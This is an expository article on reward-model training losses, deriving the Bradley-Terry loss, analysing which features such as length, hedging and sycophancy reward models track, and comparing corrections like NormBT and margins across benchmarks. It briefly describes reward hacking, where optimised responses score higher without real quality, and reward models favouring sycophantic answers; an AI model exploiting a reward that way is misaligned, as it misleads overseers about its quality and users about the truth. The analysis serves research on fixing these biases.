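# Reward-model losses beyond plain Bradley-Terry and the features they lead a model to track

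## How a reward model learns from pairs of responses

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a score for the response. Developers of chat assistants use it as a stand-in for human judgement, since people cannot grade every response in a training run. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model being trained generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the language model to raise the scores. Developers can also use the scores without further training, as in best-of-n sampling, where they draw n responses to a prompt and keep the one with the highest score.

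Nobody can write down a formula for a good response, so the reward model learns from comparisons. A labeller sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Most developers turn these picks into scores using a model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Researchers have since modified the resulting loss in many ways, but none of the modifications has become a single best practice, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). Comparing them requires understanding what the ordinary loss does.

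### From a hidden state to a score

A reward model usually starts life as a language model that can already follow instructions. Its builder attaches a small linear layer, the head, which outputs one number. The language model underneath is the backbone. It processes the prompt and response together, and at the last token it holds a vector of typically a few thousand numbers, the final hidden state h. The score is

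r = w·h,

where w is a vector of the same length that the head learns. Training normally adjusts the backbone as well as w, so the loss shapes both what h contains and which direction in h counts as good.

### Deriving the Bradley-Terry loss

Bradley and Terry's assumption is that each item has a hidden positive strength p, and that a judge prefers item i to item j with probability p_i / (p_i + p_j). Lambert follows the usual route from there. Writing each strength as the exponential of a score, p = e^r, lets the score take any value, positive or negative. For a chosen response with score r_c and a rejected one with score r_r, dividing top and bottom by e^(r_c) gives

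P(chosen preferred) = e^(r_c) / (e^(r_c) + e^(r_r)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ)) = σ(Δ).

Here Δ = r_c − r_r is the reward gap, and σ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Maximum likelihood then means finding the parameters that make the labellers' actual choices most probable. Taking logarithms and flipping the sign produces the loss for one pair:

L = −log σ(Δ) = log(1 + e^(−Δ)).

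The Bradley-Terry loss is the average of this over all labelled pairs. Its slope in the gap is

dL/dΔ = −σ(−Δ),

which is minus the probability that the model currently gives to the wrong choice. The size of the slope is therefore a measure of how hard a pair still pulls on the parameters.

| Reward gap Δ | Probability of the labelled choice | Loss | Size of slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.5 |
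| 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 | 0.119 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

The loss is about 75 times as steep when the model scores both responses equally as when it scores the preferred response 5 higher. It is steeper still when the model scores the rejected response higher, and the size of the slope approaches 1 as that gap grows.

With a linear head, the gap Δ is w·(h_c − h_r), so each step of gradient descent adds to w a multiple of the difference between the two hidden states, scaled by σ(−Δ). Over training, w moves towards the features that separate chosen from rejected responses in the training pairs, including features such as length that happen to correlate with the labels.

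### What the loss fixes and what it leaves free

Adding any function c(x) of the prompt alone to every score for that prompt raises r_c and r_r by the same amount, so the gap between them and the loss stay the same. Training therefore doesn't fix the zero point of the scores, which may differ from prompt to prompt. If one response scores 3 on a tax question and another scores 1 on a request for a poem, the loss gives us no reason to think the first is better.

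The gap is another matter. Suppose that a share p of labellers prefers response A to response B, and that each of their judgements enters the data as a separate pair. With Δ = r_A − r_B, the average loss is

−p log σ(Δ) − (1 − p) log σ(−Δ),

and its slope simplifies to σ(Δ) − p. The minimum lies where σ(Δ) = p, or equivalently

Δ = log(p / (1 − p)),

the log-odds of the preference. An even split gives a best gap of 0, a three-to-one split gives 1.1, and nine to one gives 2.2. If the labellers are unanimous there is no best gap at all: a wider one always lowers the loss, by less and less.

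So the ideal gap measures how reliably people pick A, which is not the same as how much better A is. If two responses differ only by one misspelt word and 95 labellers in 100 pick the clean one, the ideal gap is 2.9. A far more useful but controversial answer that wins 60 votes in 100 gets an ideal gap of 0.4. Several of the alternative losses were designed to make the gap measure how much better A is.

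Disagreement on this scale is normal. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) cites agreement of only about 63% between annotators on Anthropic-HH, a widely used set of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. If every pair were equally contentious, 63% agreement would mean that annotators split roughly three to one on each pair, which gives a best gap near 1.1. Real datasets mix easy pairs with pairs that annotators can't reliably tell apart, so these figures are only a rough guide.

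Most datasets also hold just one judgement per pair, so every pair looks unanimous in training. The model can approach the log-odds only by pooling over similar pairs, and a network that memorises individual labels will overshoot them. This may help explain why, as Lambert reports, most people train reward models for a single pass over the data. However, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) found that eight of the eighteen best models it lists had made two passes.

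### Features, and what it means to track one

A feature is a property of a response, such as its correctness, its length or its agreement with the user's opinion. A reward model tracks a feature if changing only that feature changes the response's score.

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an 8-billion-parameter reward model scored three versions of a one-sentence explanation of Schrödinger's cat. The correct version, which mentions quantum superposition, scored 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the sentence false but lowered the score only to 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the false version raised its score to 4.66. On this prompt, the model barely tracks correctness and seems to track length, or perhaps the scholarly tone of the added clause. These two features are hard to separate because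 it is difficult to change only one feature of a text.

The hidden state h may encode the difference between superposition and entanglement even if the score does not reflect it, because h has thousands of coordinates and the score is a single projection of h onto a vector w. A feature is readable from h if a separate predictor trained on h can recover it, but the score depends on the feature only if changing the feature moves h along w. If an edit to the response shifts h by a vector d, the score shifts by w·d, which can be zero however large d is.

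Wang and colleagues built a diffusion reward model by taking a reward model trained on pairs, freezing its backbone and replacing its scalar head with a small network that generates ratings by removing noise step by step. They trained this new head on 569,000 samples with ratings for up to 19 attributes. The system matched or beat baselines with the same backbone and data on five benchmarks, so the frozen hidden state h must have held a good deal of usable information about separate qualities, which the old head reduced to a single score. The new head is nonlinear and was trained on many new labels, so the result doesn't show how much the old score depended on any one of those qualities. Likewise, finding a feature in a reward model with a trained probe doesn't show how much the model's score depends on that feature.

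### What a different loss can change

Replacing the Bradley-Terry loss can change which pairs most affect training. The Bradley-Terry loss weights each pair's gradient by σ(−Δ), where Δ is the preferred response's reward minus the rejected response's, so pairs that the model orders wrongly or scores almost equally have the most influence. Another loss could give more weight to pairs that the model already orders correctly.

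A different loss can also change what the reward model is trained to predict. Plain Bradley-Terry fits the difference between two responses' rewards to the log-odds that one is preferred over the other, so adding the same constant to every reward for a prompt doesn't change the loss. Squared error against a rating from 0 to 4 gives each response a specific target value, so that constant is no longer arbitrary.

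Lastly, a loss can use label information that a simple choice between responses leaves out, such as the fact that the better response was "much" better, that it was accurate but rambling, or that it came second of seven. Many proposals alter two or all of these at once, which makes it hard to tell which change produced a gain.

Changing the data is separate from changing the loss. A team that collects new pairs, corrects labels or discards suspicious examples can end up with a very different score using the same formula. But multiplying a pair's loss by a fixed number has the same average effect as showing that pair more often, so a fixed weight amounts to a change of data unless it comes from something the labeller said about the pair.

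### The yardsticks, and how current they are

The oldest common benchmark is *RewardBench* (2024), which has about 3,000 prompts covering chat, safety and reasoning, each with a chosen and a rejected response. A reward model is counted as correct when it gives the chosen response the higher reward, so guessing yields 50% accuracy. The size of the gap between the two rewards doesn't affect the score, so two models can have the same accuracy and very different gaps.

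Scores on RewardBench are now close to the maximum. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports 97.8% for a model with 8 billion parameters trained with the plain Bradley-Terry loss. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) reports 93.6% for its new method and 93.1% for the baseline. That half-point difference is about one standard error for an accuracy of 93% on 3,000 pairs, not counting random variation between training runs.

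Contamination also makes RewardBench scores less reliable. According to *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), the makers of one leading training set had to remove 4,957 pairs that overlapped with RewardBench prompts. Liu and colleagues compared 31 open reward models and found that a rise from about 80% to above 90% on RewardBench brought no consistent gain on newer tests. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among top models, RewardBench scores correlate negatively with the results of RLHF. Small differences on RewardBench are therefore very weak evidence that one loss is better than another.

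RM-Bench comes closer to measuring what a score tracks. For most of its 1,327 prompts, GPT-4o wrote both the correct response and the wrong one, so the correct response is not simply the work of a better writer. Each response exists in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. The benchmark compares every style of the correct response with every style of the wrong one, which gives a three-by-three grid. The correct response is more elaborate in the Easy cells, the styles match in the Normal cells, and the wrong response is more elaborate in the Hard cells. A score that depends only on content should do well in all of them, while one that tracks length or formatting does well on Easy and badly on Hard. The benchmark does not fully separate style from content, because concise chat answers average 40 tokens and detailed ones about 350 or more, so the concise versions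 must omit some content. When the benchmark appeared, a leading model scored 46.6% under style interference, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

RM-Bench scores can also change substantially with the training data, even when the loss function stays the same. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model with the Bradley-Terry loss on a standard set of pairs, and it scored 87.6% on Easy and 42.4% on Hard. When they reweighted the pairs and trained again with the same loss, Easy fell to 73.6%, Hard rose to 56.6%, and overall accuracy barely changed. They had derived the weights from RM-Bench itself, so the gain on Hard partly reflects fitting to the test.

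The Skywork gain is larger, from 49.3% on Hard for an earlier model built on Llama 3.1 8B to 86.5% for the main successor on that backbone, which was trained on 26 million curated pairs. Liu and colleagues at Skywork also found that, among 27-billion-parameter models from one Gemma-based family, every variant with a modified loss scored lower on average than the original. They limit that claim to the one family. Still, when an experiment changes both the loss and the data, we can't attribute an improvement to the loss.

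Malik and colleagues built RewardBench 2, the direct successor to RewardBench, largely from unpublished human prompts. For most of the benchmark, a reward model must pick the one correct response out of four, so random guessing would score 25%. Models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original. The ties section uses questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", and checks whether the gap in reward between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones. It is one of the few tests in which the size of a gap matters. Across 113 reward models, benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with best-of-16 results on tasks such as mathematics and coding. The best Skywork model already averages 86.5% overall, but only 67.8% on following precise instructions.

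Researchers now tend to report results on several benchmarks. *RM-OPD* (2026) uses eight, including RM-Bench and both versions of RewardBench, while *Diffusion Reward Models* uses five and omits the original RewardBench.

Another way to test a reward model is to use it to select responses. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) replaces the human labellers with a "gold" reward model, which labels the pairs used to train a second reward model. Best-of-n sampling then picks the response that the second model scores highest, and the gold model scores that response too. As n grows, the selected responses get higher scores from the second model, but their gold scores may level off or fall. This is reward hacking, in which responses get higher scores from the reward model without having the quality that the scores should measure.

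The method remains in use. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) applies it to reward models trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, with 8,192 sampled responses per prompt. Selecting from this many responses picks out extreme ones, where a reward model's rare mistakes matter most and its average accuracy on ordinary pairs is a poor guide to how well it performs. The drawback is that "true quality" here is the score given by another neural network, the gold model, so any bias in that model is treated as correct.

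## Which features the plain Bradley-Terry loss favours

The Bradley-Terry loss has no term for length, correctness or any other named feature, and using any feature that helps predict the labels lowers it. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) show in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* that minimising the loss maximises a lower bound on the mutual information between the labels and the text of the pairs, which measures how much knowing the text reduces uncertainty about the labels. Both length and correctness can supply some of that information. At the minimum of the loss, the labels and the capacity of the backbone would determine how much each feature counts. Training usually stops long before that, so the order in which the model learns features also matters.

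### Prediction error times distance

Write d = h_c − h_r for the difference between the two hidden states, so that the reward gap is Δ = w·d. The chain rule then gives the gradient for the head:

∇_w L = −σ(−Δ)(h_c − h_r).

The size of this vector is σ(−Δ)·‖h_c − h_r‖. The first factor, σ(−Δ), is the prediction error, the probability that the model assigns to the wrong choice. The second, ‖h_c − h_r‖, is the distance between the hidden states, which does not depend on whether the model ranks the pair correctly.

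Suppose the model scores both responses equally in each of two pairs, so that the error is 0.5 for both. The hidden states lie 10 apart in one pair and 1 apart in the other. A step with learning rate η adds 0.5ηd to w, so the updates have sizes 5η and 0.5η. Each update widens its own pair's score gap by 0.5η‖d‖², which is 50η for the distant pair and 0.5η for the close one. The updates therefore differ by a factor of 10, and their effects on the gaps by a factor of 100.

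The distant pair's advantage fades because its error shrinks as its gap widens. If we freeze the backbone, take small steps and assume that the two difference vectors are perpendicular, we can solve for the path of each gap. When the distant pair's gap reaches 2, the model gives the right choice a probability of 88%. The close pair's gap is only 0.04 at that point, which gives a probability of 51%. The distant pair still produces more than twice the update of the close one (1.2 against 0.5), and its update stays larger until its gap is about 3.

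The backbone's gradient contains the same prediction error. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When Distance Distracts*, show that the size of the remaining factor is at most a constant times the distance between the two responses' hidden states. This holds if the backbone's derivatives at the two responses differ by no more than a fixed multiple of that distance. Because this is only an upper bound, a distant pair could still produce a small update. In practice, the distance correlated with the size of the gap's gradient over all parameters. The correlation was 0.93 in a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters. In a Llama model with 3 billion, it was 0.68 at the start and rose to 0.93 after some training.

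Xie and colleagues conclude that pairs with very different responses dominate training at the expense of pairs with subtle differences. Distance between responses produces a bias towards style only if style also correlates with the labels. Otherwise, style pulls w in opposite directions in different pairs and the pulls cancel. Style usually does correlate with the labels. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang and colleagues cite figures showing that the longer response is chosen in 56–63% of pairs across open preference datasets.

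In a made-up dataset, the longer response wins 60% of the pairs and the correct one wins 90%. Length moves the hidden state by 10 in one direction, and correctness moves it by 1 in a perpendicular direction. When every reward gap is 0, gradient descent moves w in proportion to 0.5 × 10 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 1 along the length direction and 0.5 × 1 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.4 along the correctness direction. Each feature's contribution to the gap is this movement times the feature's size, so after one step length counts 25 times as much as correctness. At the minimum of the loss, correctness would count about five times as much as length. If the two features are independent given the label, their contributions to the gap would be 2.2 for correctness and 0.4 for length, the log-odds of 90% and 60%. Stopping training early can therefore leave a reward model that overrates length, even though fully minimising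 the loss would not.

### Correcting for distance

Xie and colleagues illustrate the problem with two programs meant to return the largest prime factor of n. The correct program checks whether each candidate j is prime and the wrong one checks n instead, so they differ by a single character. There is little doubt about the label, but the programs' hidden states are close together and the pair has little effect on training. The hidden states of a refusal and a set of harmful instructions are much further apart.

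The researchers grouped pairs by reward gap, which holds the prediction error nearly constant within a group. Gradients still grew with the distance between the two responses in every group. Among RewardBench's categories, Reasoning (code and mathematics) has the smallest distances between paired responses and the smallest gradients.

Their correction, NormBT, multiplies each pair's loss by

μ / (‖h_c − h_r‖ + ε),

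where μ is a running average of the distance over recent batches and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. With μ = 5.5, the pairs that lie 10 and 1 apart get weights of 0.55 and 5.5, and both updates to w come out at 2.75. The optimiser treats the weight as a constant, because otherwise the model could lower its loss simply by pushing hidden states apart. The weight is the same whichever response the labeller chose, so the ideal gap for a contested pair is still the log-odds of the preference. NormBT changes which pairs have the most influence and leaves the meaning of the score alone.

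Xie and colleagues trained two small backbones for one epoch on 80,000 pairs from each of two datasets: Unified-Feedback, which pools several open collections, and a curated set from Skywork. The table shows RewardBench accuracy in percent.

| Backbone and training pairs | Reasoning, plain loss | Reasoning, NormBT | Overall, plain loss | Overall, NormBT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, Unified-Feedback | 75.4 | 80.7 | 72.3 | 73.6 |
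| Llama 3.2 3B, Unified-Feedback | 71.7 | 76.9 | 75.2 | 77.0 |
| Gemma 2B, Skywork | 77.5 | 80.7 | 78.6 | 80.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Skywork | 67.1 | 74.6 | 80.3 | 81.5 |

NormBT raised accuracy on Reasoning, where the argument predicts a gain, by an average of 5.3 points. With five random seeds per loss on 40,000 pairs, the gain was 5.2 ± 2.1 points on Reasoning and 1.5 ± 0.6 overall, so it is probably real but its size is uncertain. NormBT also picked better responses in best-of-n sampling with up to 402 candidates, according to a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model.

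NormBT needs its running average because hidden-state distances drift as the backbone trains. Without it, Gemma's Reasoning accuracy fell to 65.0%, ten points below the plain loss. Gradient clipping, which caps the size of each batch's update without weighting individual pairs, reached 78.0% and so achieved about half of NormBT's gain over the plain loss. Some of NormBT's improvement may therefore come from steadier optimisation rather than from rebalancing the pairs.

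Two hidden states can also be close together because neither response is better. Xie and colleagues' data had no pairs with identical ratings, and they warn that NormBT may amplify noise where near-duplicates are common. They also trained with stochastic gradient descent, whereas many teams use Adam, which rescales each parameter's updates by their recent size. Adam doesn't equalise how much each pair in a batch contributes to an update, so the imbalance should persist, but its effect could be larger or smaller than with stochastic gradient descent.

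### What unlimited training would do

Early in training, large differences between hidden states have the most influence. This changes if training continues indefinitely. If the backbone is frozen and some w gives every pair in the data a positive gap, the data are separable and the loss has no minimum, because doubling w doubles every gap and lowers the loss further.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2018) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that, in this case, the size of w grows without limit, roughly as the logarithm of the number of steps, and every gap grows with it. The direction of w tends to that of the maximum-margin separator, which is the shortest w that satisfies w·d_i ≥ 1 for every pair i. For a given size of w, this direction makes the smallest gap as large as possible.

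The loss scales each pair's gradient by its prediction error, σ(−Δ), where Δ is the reward gap between the preferred and rejected responses. For large gaps this is close to e^(−Δ), so a pair with a gap of 5 has about 150 times the error of a pair with a gap of 10. As the gaps grow during training, the pairs with the smallest gaps come to supply almost the whole gradient, however many other pairs there are.

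The maximum-margin separator can weight a shortcut feature very differently from a model early in training. Suppose again that length moves the hidden state by 10 and correctness by 1. If the chosen response is both longer and correct in every pair, each difference vector is (10, 1). The separator points in the same direction, so length supplies 100 parts in 101 of the gap. Now add one pair in which the correct response is the shorter one, with difference vector (−10, 1). The shortest w that satisfies both constraints is (0, 1), which ignores length. In the limit of training, this one pair is enough to remove the weight on length, however many pairs agree with the shortcut, as long as correctness separates them all.

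One epoch of fine-tuning may end far from this limit. In Xie and colleagues' set-up, 80,000 pairs in batches of 256 make about 310 steps. In the theorem, the error in the direction of w shrinks as one over the logarithm of the number of steps, so halving it requires squaring the number of steps, to nearly 100,000, or about 310 passes over the data. Their learning rate also falls during the run, which slows progress further.

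The theorem's assumptions don't fit fine-tuning well either. Labellers contradict one another on similar pairs, and when no score can fit all their labels, the loss reaches its minimum at finite score gaps. Fine-tuning also updates the backbone, so the difference vectors, which the theorem assumes are fixed, change during training. The early training dynamics are therefore a better guide to a typical reward model than the maximum-margin separator.

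### Editing one feature at a time

Gradients can explain why a reward model might give a feature too much weight, but establishing whether a trained model tracks that feature requires measurement. The most direct method is to edit the feature in a response and score the response again.

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five released reward models, all trained on preference pairs. Three belong to Skywork's V2 series, one comes from the Allen Institute for AI, and the oldest is a DeBERTa model from OpenAssistant. For each of a set of school mathematics questions, the researchers had a language model write an incorrect answer, a concise correct answer, and a verbose rewrite of the correct answer. The incorrect answers averaged 184 words, the concise correct ones 171, and the verbose rewrites 477. The table shows how often, in percent, each reward model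 scored the correct answer above the incorrect one.

| Reward model | Concise correct answer | Verbose correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 | 83.7 |
| Skywork, Qwen3 0.6B | 79.3 | 67.5 |
| Skywork, Qwen3 8B | 84.9 | 71.0 |
| Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | 75.2 | 67.7 |
| Allen Institute, Llama 3.1 8B | 81.2 | 56.2 |

A model that tracked only correctness would have the same figure in both columns. The DeBERTa model can't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones when their lengths are similar, and it does well on verbose answers only because it favours length. The other four models favour shorter answers. Fein and colleagues attribute this to overcorrection, since the makers of these models curated their data to remove a preference for long answers. The rewriting may also have introduced repetition or mistakes that a careful judge would mark down, so the penalty on length itself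 could be smaller than it appears.

The same team measured the effect of hedging by placing "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before an answer. When only the correct answer was hedged, accuracy fell by 9 to 31 points depending on the model, and by 23 on average. The four newer models penalised hedging whether or not doubt was justified. On a multiple-choice version of the mathematics questions, they scored the correct answer higher without the hedge at least 99% of the time, even on questions where they had ranked the options wrongly.

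To test for sycophancy, the researchers added a suggested answer to the user's message. They kept only questions on which the reward model had picked the right answer without a suggestion. When the suggestion was wrong, the models picked it in 24% to 63% of cases (ideally 0%). DeBERTa had the highest rate, but it isn't clear how much of this is deference to the user. Even when the suggestion was right, DeBERTa picked the right answer only 60% of the time, down from 100% without a suggestion, so almost any change to the prompt seems to change its ranking.

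### Looking inside the reward model

A probe is a direction in the hidden state that corresponds to a feature. Fein and colleagues built their length probe p by subtracting the average hidden state of concise answers from that of verbose ones and scaling the difference to norm 1. They then removed this direction from every hidden state by replacing h with h − (p·h)p. This changes the score by −(p·h)(w·p), where w is the head's weight vector. The change is zero if w·p = 0, so removal tests whether the score depends on the feature.

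For the Allen Institute model, removing the length direction raised accuracy on verbose correct answers from 56% to 76% and left accuracy on concise ones almost unchanged. Most of that model's length penalty lay along that one direction. In Skywork's Llama model, the same operation gained only two points. The method also failed for sycophancy, because the researchers couldn't reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other losses.

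Li and colleagues add a training term that removes information about length, sycophancy or format from the hidden states, although a score can be unbiased even if the hidden states keep that information.

Correlating reward with length is easier, but the result depends on which responses are compared. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, pooled responses to all the prompts in AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, and found an average absolute correlation of 0.32 across five reward models. Fein and colleagues compared responses to the same prompt and found 0.10. The Bradley-Terry loss doesn't fix the zero point of each prompt's scores, so a pooled correlation mixes the effect of length with arbitrary differences between prompts. Only the correlation within a prompt is relevant to which response best-of-n sampling will pick.

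Sparse autoencoders make it unnecessary to choose a feature in advance. They rewrite a hidden state as a combination of a few active features from a very large dictionary. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, trained one on the middle layer of Llama 3 models and attached a linear head to its features. They then trained the head and the lower half of the backbone with the Bradley-Terry loss. The score is

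r = Σ z_i w_i,

where z_i is the activation of feature i and w_i its weight, so every part of the score belongs to a particular feature. GPT-4o wrote a description of each feature from the passages that activate it. Feature 58353, for example, responds to calculations and programming and has a weight of +0.0008.

A feature with a positive weight may not decide any comparisons. Two answers to the same programming question probably both activate feature 58353, and whatever they share cancels out of the reward gap between them. The same caution applies to models that combine named attribute scores through a gate. Switching features off gives better evidence of their effect. Wang and colleagues report that another method, SteerRM, suppressed features related to Markdown formatting in a released reward model, which raised the model's accuracy on RM-Bench Hard by 10.3 points and lowered it on Easy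 by 5.5.

### Tracing a bias to training pairs

Susceptibilities link a reward model's bias to the training pairs that produce it. Wang and colleagues start from a trained reward model and sample many nearby parameter settings that also fit the training data well. At each setting, they record the loss on every training pair and on each split of RM-Bench. If settings with a lower loss on a pair also tend to have a lower loss on the Hard split, giving that pair more weight should improve accuracy on that split. The susceptibility is minus the covariance of the two losses, with the pair's loss measured relative to the average training loss. Computing susceptibilities for a 9-billion-parameter model took about 2,000 GPU-hours.

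The resulting weight for a training pair tends to be lower the more words the chosen response has relative to the rejected one, though the correlation is not strong (−0.23). Pairs with more lists and headings in the chosen response also tend to get lower weights, but this correlation almost vanishes among pairs of similar length. Much of the apparent bias towards formatting in this dataset may therefore be a bias towards length.

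In 2,112 pairs, under 3% of the data, the rejected response is a short refusal and the chosen response is at least twice as long. These pairs had an average weight of 0.27, against 0.97 for the whole dataset. Retraining on the reweighted dataset lowered accuracy by 44 points on the Easy comparisons for sensitive requests that deserve an answer. When Wang and colleagues reset these pairs' weights to 1 and retrained, the drop shrank to 13 points. The model had therefore learned much of its tendency to score a full answer above an unnecessary refusal from a small set of labels, which a reweighting aimed at length had suppressed.

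### Biases that are correlated with each other

Lamparth and colleagues argue that this kind of side effect is common because features such as length, confidence and sycophancy are correlated with each other and with quality. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model by reinforcement learning, using Skywork's Llama reward model and subtracting a penalty for each token. With the strongest penalty, average length fell from 204 tokens to 170, the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Without a penalty, training left confidence and accuracy unchanged.

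Lamparth and colleagues interpret this as optimisation pressure moving from length to confidence. That is plausible because cutting a hedge both shortens the answer and raises its score from the reward model. But the penalty may also have removed reasoning that helped the model recall facts, which would lower accuracy even if the reward model had no bias against hedging.

They found another such correlation in 14,375 replies by eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Replies that took the person's side were 125 characters shorter on average, after adjusting for model and prompt. A penalty on length could therefore favour sycophantic replies in this setting.

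### Labels, backbone or loss

The pairwise loss alone probably doesn't explain these reward models' biases. All of the models learned from pairs, but their biases vary a great deal even between models whose losses are the same or nearly so. The Allen Institute model and Skywork's Llama model both use Llama 3.1 8B, but the first agreed with wrong suggestions 58% of the time and the second 31%. The most obvious explanation is that their training data differ. Skywork's two Qwen3 models share a training pipeline, but the smaller one agreed 43% of the time and the larger one 24%, which suggests that the backbone affects this bias.

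*Patterning in Practice* reports a more controlled comparison. Four backbones of 2 to 27 billion parameters, trained on the same pairs with the same loss, scored between 41.5% and 46.6% on RM-Bench Hard. Reweighting the pairs raised the scores by 13.6 to 16.0 points for the three Gemma 2 models, but only by 2.8 ± 1.6 for Llama 3.1 8B, with weights computed on one of the Gemma models. So the effect of changing the data also depends on the backbone.

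Some results fit the distance argument. Before reweighting, Wang and colleagues' 9-billion-parameter model scored 88.7% on Easy and 21.4% on Hard in mathematics, where the right and wrong answers may differ in a single step. On requests that the model should refuse, where the two responses are very different, it scored 99.1% on Easy and 96.9% on Hard. Style therefore had a much larger effect where the responses were similar in content. But clearer or more plentiful labels for refusals would produce the same pattern.

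Xie and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of the loss, because they also compared NormBT with the plain loss on RM-Bench, which sets style against correctness. The model trained with the plain loss scored 84.6% on Easy and 29.5% on Hard, and the one trained with NormBT scored 83.8% and 32.5%. The difference between Easy and Hard, a rough measure of reliance on style, fell from 55.1 points to 51.4, or about 7%. In Wang and colleagues' main experiment, reweighting the data cut the same difference from 45.2 points to 17.0, though the weights were fitted to the benchmark. Xie and colleagues tested only one model per loss, and NormBT adjusts only one property of the Bradley-Terry loss, so a different loss might reduce the difference further. Still, if unequal distances were the main cause of style bias, correcting for them should have reduced it much more.

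## Adding a margin to the pairwise loss

The plain Bradley-Terry loss treats a pair in which one response is far better exactly like a pair in which it is barely better. One simple change is to subtract a number m, the margin, from the reward gap:

L = −log σ(Δ − m).

The loss curve keeps its shape and moves m to the right, so a pair needs a gap that is larger by m to reach the same loss. The slope becomes

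dL/dΔ = −σ(m − Δ).

At a gap of 2, the size of the slope is 0.119 without a margin, 0.269 with m = 1 and 0.731 with m = 3. So a pair that has little influence on training under the plain loss has about six times as much with a margin of 3.

The margin can be the same for every pair or depend on how strongly the labeller preferred the chosen response. Some methods estimate the margin without labels for preference strength.

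### The best gap with a margin

Suppose again that a share p of judges prefers response A to response B, and that the same margin applies whichever response wins. The average loss is

−p log σ(Δ − m) − (1 − p) log σ(−Δ − m),

and its slope is zero where

p σ(m − Δ) = (1 − p) σ(m + Δ).

Writing k = p/(1 − p) for the odds and u = e^Δ, and multiplying out the two sigmoids, gives

u² − (k − 1)e^m u − k = 0.

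The best gap is the logarithm of the positive root. When m = 0, the equation factors into (u − k)(u + 1) = 0, so the positive root is u = k and the gap equals the log-odds, as before. The table shows how a margin changes the gap.

| Share preferring A | Best gap, m = 0 | Best gap, m = 1 | Best gap, m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.73 | 2.32 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 1.78 | 3.70 |
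| 90% | 2.20 | 3.10 | 5.08 |

An even split keeps a gap of 0, but all other gaps grow, so the gaps no longer equal log-odds. Putting the gap of 3.70 through a sigmoid gives a 98% preference for A, but only 75% of judges prefer A.

The stretching happens because the two terms inside the logarithms no longer add up to 1. With m = 3 and a gap of 0, each response wins with probability 0.047, and the remaining 0.905 can be interpreted as the probability of a tie. The data contain no ties, so training shrinks this remainder by widening the gap in the direction most judges favour.

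With a constant margin, a larger majority also still gets a larger gap. Margins that vary with preference strength can change that order. In the earlier examples, a misspelt word decided one pair by 95 votes to 5, and a useful but controversial answer won another by 60 to 40. If the first pair has a margin of 0, its ideal gap is 2.9, the same as under the plain loss. A margin of 3 on the second pair raises its ideal gap from 0.4 to 2.3, which is still smaller than the first pair's but much closer to it.

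Strength labels can do more than this when the two camps feel differently. Suppose that judges split evenly, but those who prefer A call it significantly better (margin m_A) and those who prefer B call it only slightly better (margin m_B). The slope is then zero at

Δ = (m_A − m_B)/2.

With margins of 3 and 1, A gets a gap of 1 even though it won only half of the votes, while the plain loss would give a gap of 0. The gap of 1 reflects how much better the judges found A, information that comes from the labels and that a constant margin could not supply.

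### A margin as a weight on the pair

For large gaps, the slope of the margin loss, σ(m − Δ), is about e^m · e^(−Δ), compared with about e^(−Δ) for the plain loss. A margin therefore multiplies the influence of a pair with a large gap by about e^m, which is 2.7 for m = 1 and 20 for m = 3.

A margin multiplies the slope of the loss by a factor that shrinks as the score gap between the preferred and rejected responses falls. For m = 3, the factor is 18 at a gap of 5, 6 at a gap of 2 and 1.9 at a gap of 0. When the model scores the rejected response 5 higher, the factor is barely above 1, because the slope is already close to its maximum of 1. A margin therefore mostly prolongs training on pairs that the model already orders correctly, whereas an ordinary weight would multiply a pair's influence by the same factor at every gap.

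If the backbone is frozen and the data are separable, this extra influence disappears in the limit. The weights w grow without bound, and a one-time increase of m in a pair's gap offsets the factor of e^m. A margin of 3 that matters when gaps are around 2 hardly matters once they reach 300. The direction of w still approaches that of the maximum-margin separator (whose "margin" is the smallest gap in the data, a different quantity from m). Byrd and Lipton observed the same fading in neural networks in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2019), where weights on training examples affected the model early on but had less effect over successive epochs. Reward models usually train for one or two epochs, so a margin can still affect them.

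A constant margin doesn't change the relative weight of features at the first step. In the made-up dataset where the longer response wins 60% of pairs and the correct one wins 90%, every gap starts at 0, so the margin changes every pair's slope from 0.5 to σ(m). This makes the update larger but leaves its direction the same, so length still counts 25 times as much as correctness.

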